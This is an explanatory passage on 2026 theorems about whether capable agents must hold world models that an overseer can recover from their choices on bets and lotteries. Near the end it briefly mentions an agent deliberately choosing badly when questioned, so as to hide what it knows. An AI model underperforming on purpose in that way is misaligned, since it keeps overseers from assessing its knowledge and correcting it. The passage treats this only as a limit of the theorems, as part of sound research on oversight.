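In February 2026, Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped two of the assumptions. The first was that the agent is deterministic. A robot that chooses its button by tossing a coin succeeds exactly half the time, whatever $k$ is. That is always at least half of the best possible rate, so the robot satisfies the regret bound for $\delta = 0.5$ and reveals nothing. The new theorem therefore requires $\delta$ to be below one half. The overseer now looks for the point where green becomes the more probable choice. With $N$ trials and a true probability $p$, the error is at most

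$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For the door, with $\delta = 0.2$ and 100 trials, this is 0.081, compared with 0.051 for a deterministic robot.

The other assumption was that the agent sees the true state. Cifuentes proved that the same bound holds if the agent gets only partial information about the state, or none. This is because the goals have no deadline. A blind robot only has to decide which button to press first. If it then acts at random, it will eventually find the door and push it 100 times, so it has the same chance of winning each bet as a robot that can see.

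But the goals still refer to the true states, so the robot can succeed without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and all states looked the same, a perfect robot wouldn't need to know any of the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. And the theorem gives no reason to think that a blind robot could learn to choose the right button.

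### Fewer goals and smaller models

The bets about the door are complicated goals, since each accepts a large set of the $2^{100}$ possible sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes also showed that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough, at least for deterministic agents. For example, the robot may have to choose between the door opening on one push and staying shut on several pushes in a row. A perfect robot prefers three failures to one success, since $0.7^3 = 0.343$ is more than 0.3, but prefers one success to four failures, since $0.7^4 = 0.240$. Together, these choices imply that the probability is between about 0.276 and 0.318. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error falls roughly as $(\log N)/N$. However, the agent must choose well even when success is almost impossible. The door stays shut 100 times in a row about once in $3 \times 10^{15}$ attempts,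 so nobody could confirm this competence by counting successes.

An agent that can do fewer things can have a less complete world model. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent that can carry out a set of instructions, such as "pick up a block", must have a model that predicts the results of those actions where they are possible. It does not need to model anything else. In simulated tabletop robotics, they found that limiting a language model's predictions to such actions earned higher rewards than using it as a full world model, which was inefficient and inaccurate.

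Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, went furthest in this direction. They consider the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural and ask what an agent must know to maximize a single reward function. They proved that if someone considers all transition probabilities equally likely in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, learning which policy is optimal gives them exactly $S \log_2 A$ bits of information about the environment, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state. The proof swaps the effects of different actions to show that every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, much as the retargetability theorems permute rewards.

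With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits of information, while a full model has 1,900 independent probabilities. This is consistent with the theorem about myopic agents. Learning that one lever is better than another rules out half of the possible environments without ruling out any value for either lever's probability. Harwood and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent have many goals, but their agent must be perfect, and an overseer can't use their result to reconstruct the agent's world.

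### Good on average

The regret bound in the 2025 theorem applies to every goal, and a single complete failure violates it. In March 2026, Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required only that regret be low on average over all bets about all transitions. His agents may also choose at random. He starts from an exact formula for the regret on a single bet. If the better side wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the agent chooses the worse side with probability $w$, its regret is at least

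$$w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For the door at $k = 20$, choosing the wrong button 10% of the time lowers the success rate by nearly 10% of its best value. At $k = 30$, where the bet is close, the same error rate lowers it by less than 2%. An agent with low regret must therefore choose correctly on clear bets, and these determine roughly where the switch must come.

If the average regret is at most $\bar\delta$, the average error over all transitions is at most

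$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}} + \bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma},$$

plus a term of order $1/N$. Here $\gamma$ is any number between 0 and one half, and it sets how large $m$ must be for a bet to count as clear. With $\gamma = 1/4$, an average regret of 1% and 10,000 trials, the bound is about 0.032.

The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, because an agent with low average regret may know nothing about a few transitions. A low average error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In a world with 20 states, the results of each action have probabilities that add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. A "model" that sets every probability to zero therefore has an average error of 0.05. An agent that always bets on "at most $k$" acts on this model, and its average regret is also about 0.05. With 1,000 states, both figures fall to about 0.001.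 Average regret must be well below these levels to show that the agent has learned anything.

Nayebi recognizes this weakness in Conant and Ashby's theorem. For agents that don't see the true state, he assumes that the evaluation includes enough clear bets on each side. These bets are about future observations, such as whether a light will come on after a given series of actions, so they avoid the odd case where an agent can't tell that it has met its goal. Low average regret then means that the agent usually picks the more likely result.

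An overseer can't recover probabilities from such yes-or-no bets. If a light will come on with probability 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in another, a perfect agent bets on the light in both. Nayebi therefore adds a comparison with lotteries. The agent chooses between betting on the light and taking a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent prefers the light to six of the ten tickets in the first world and to nine in the second, which reveals the two probabilities. With $K$ lotteries, the average squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. The overseer recovers predictions about observations, not the hidden states behind them.

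He also proved that such agents need memory. Suppose a robot sees the same closed door whether or not it locked the door earlier. If its memory is the same in both cases, then in at least one of them it will bet badly on whether the door will open.

### Competence that nobody has checked

The recovery theorems for fully observed worlds still assume that there are finitely many states, that probabilities don't change, and that the agent can always return to any earlier state. The last assumption rules out permanent shutdown and other irreversible harms, which an overseer would especially want to predict.

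The agent must also be competent at a very large number of strange tasks. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 trials, there are 202,000 bets of the kind used for the door. An overseer can ask about each one, but the regret bound compares the agent with the best possible agent, and she may need a model of the world to know how well the best possible agent would do. If the robot wins half its bets at $k = 30$, it is close to the best possible rate of 55%, but she can't tell that without knowing how often the door opens. She can be more confident about tasks where the agent almost always succeeds, since no agent could do much better.

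An agent may know more than its choices reveal. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a good world model but poor planning could violate the regret bound, though researchers might still find the model by examining the agent's activations. An agent that deliberately chose badly when questioned would also violate the bound.

None of these papers shows that a deployed system meets the conditions of its theorem. Richens and colleagues suggest trying the algorithm on existing research agents that accept arbitrary goals written in the formal language they use. Agents without a built-in model would be a better test than the ones in the 2025 experiment.
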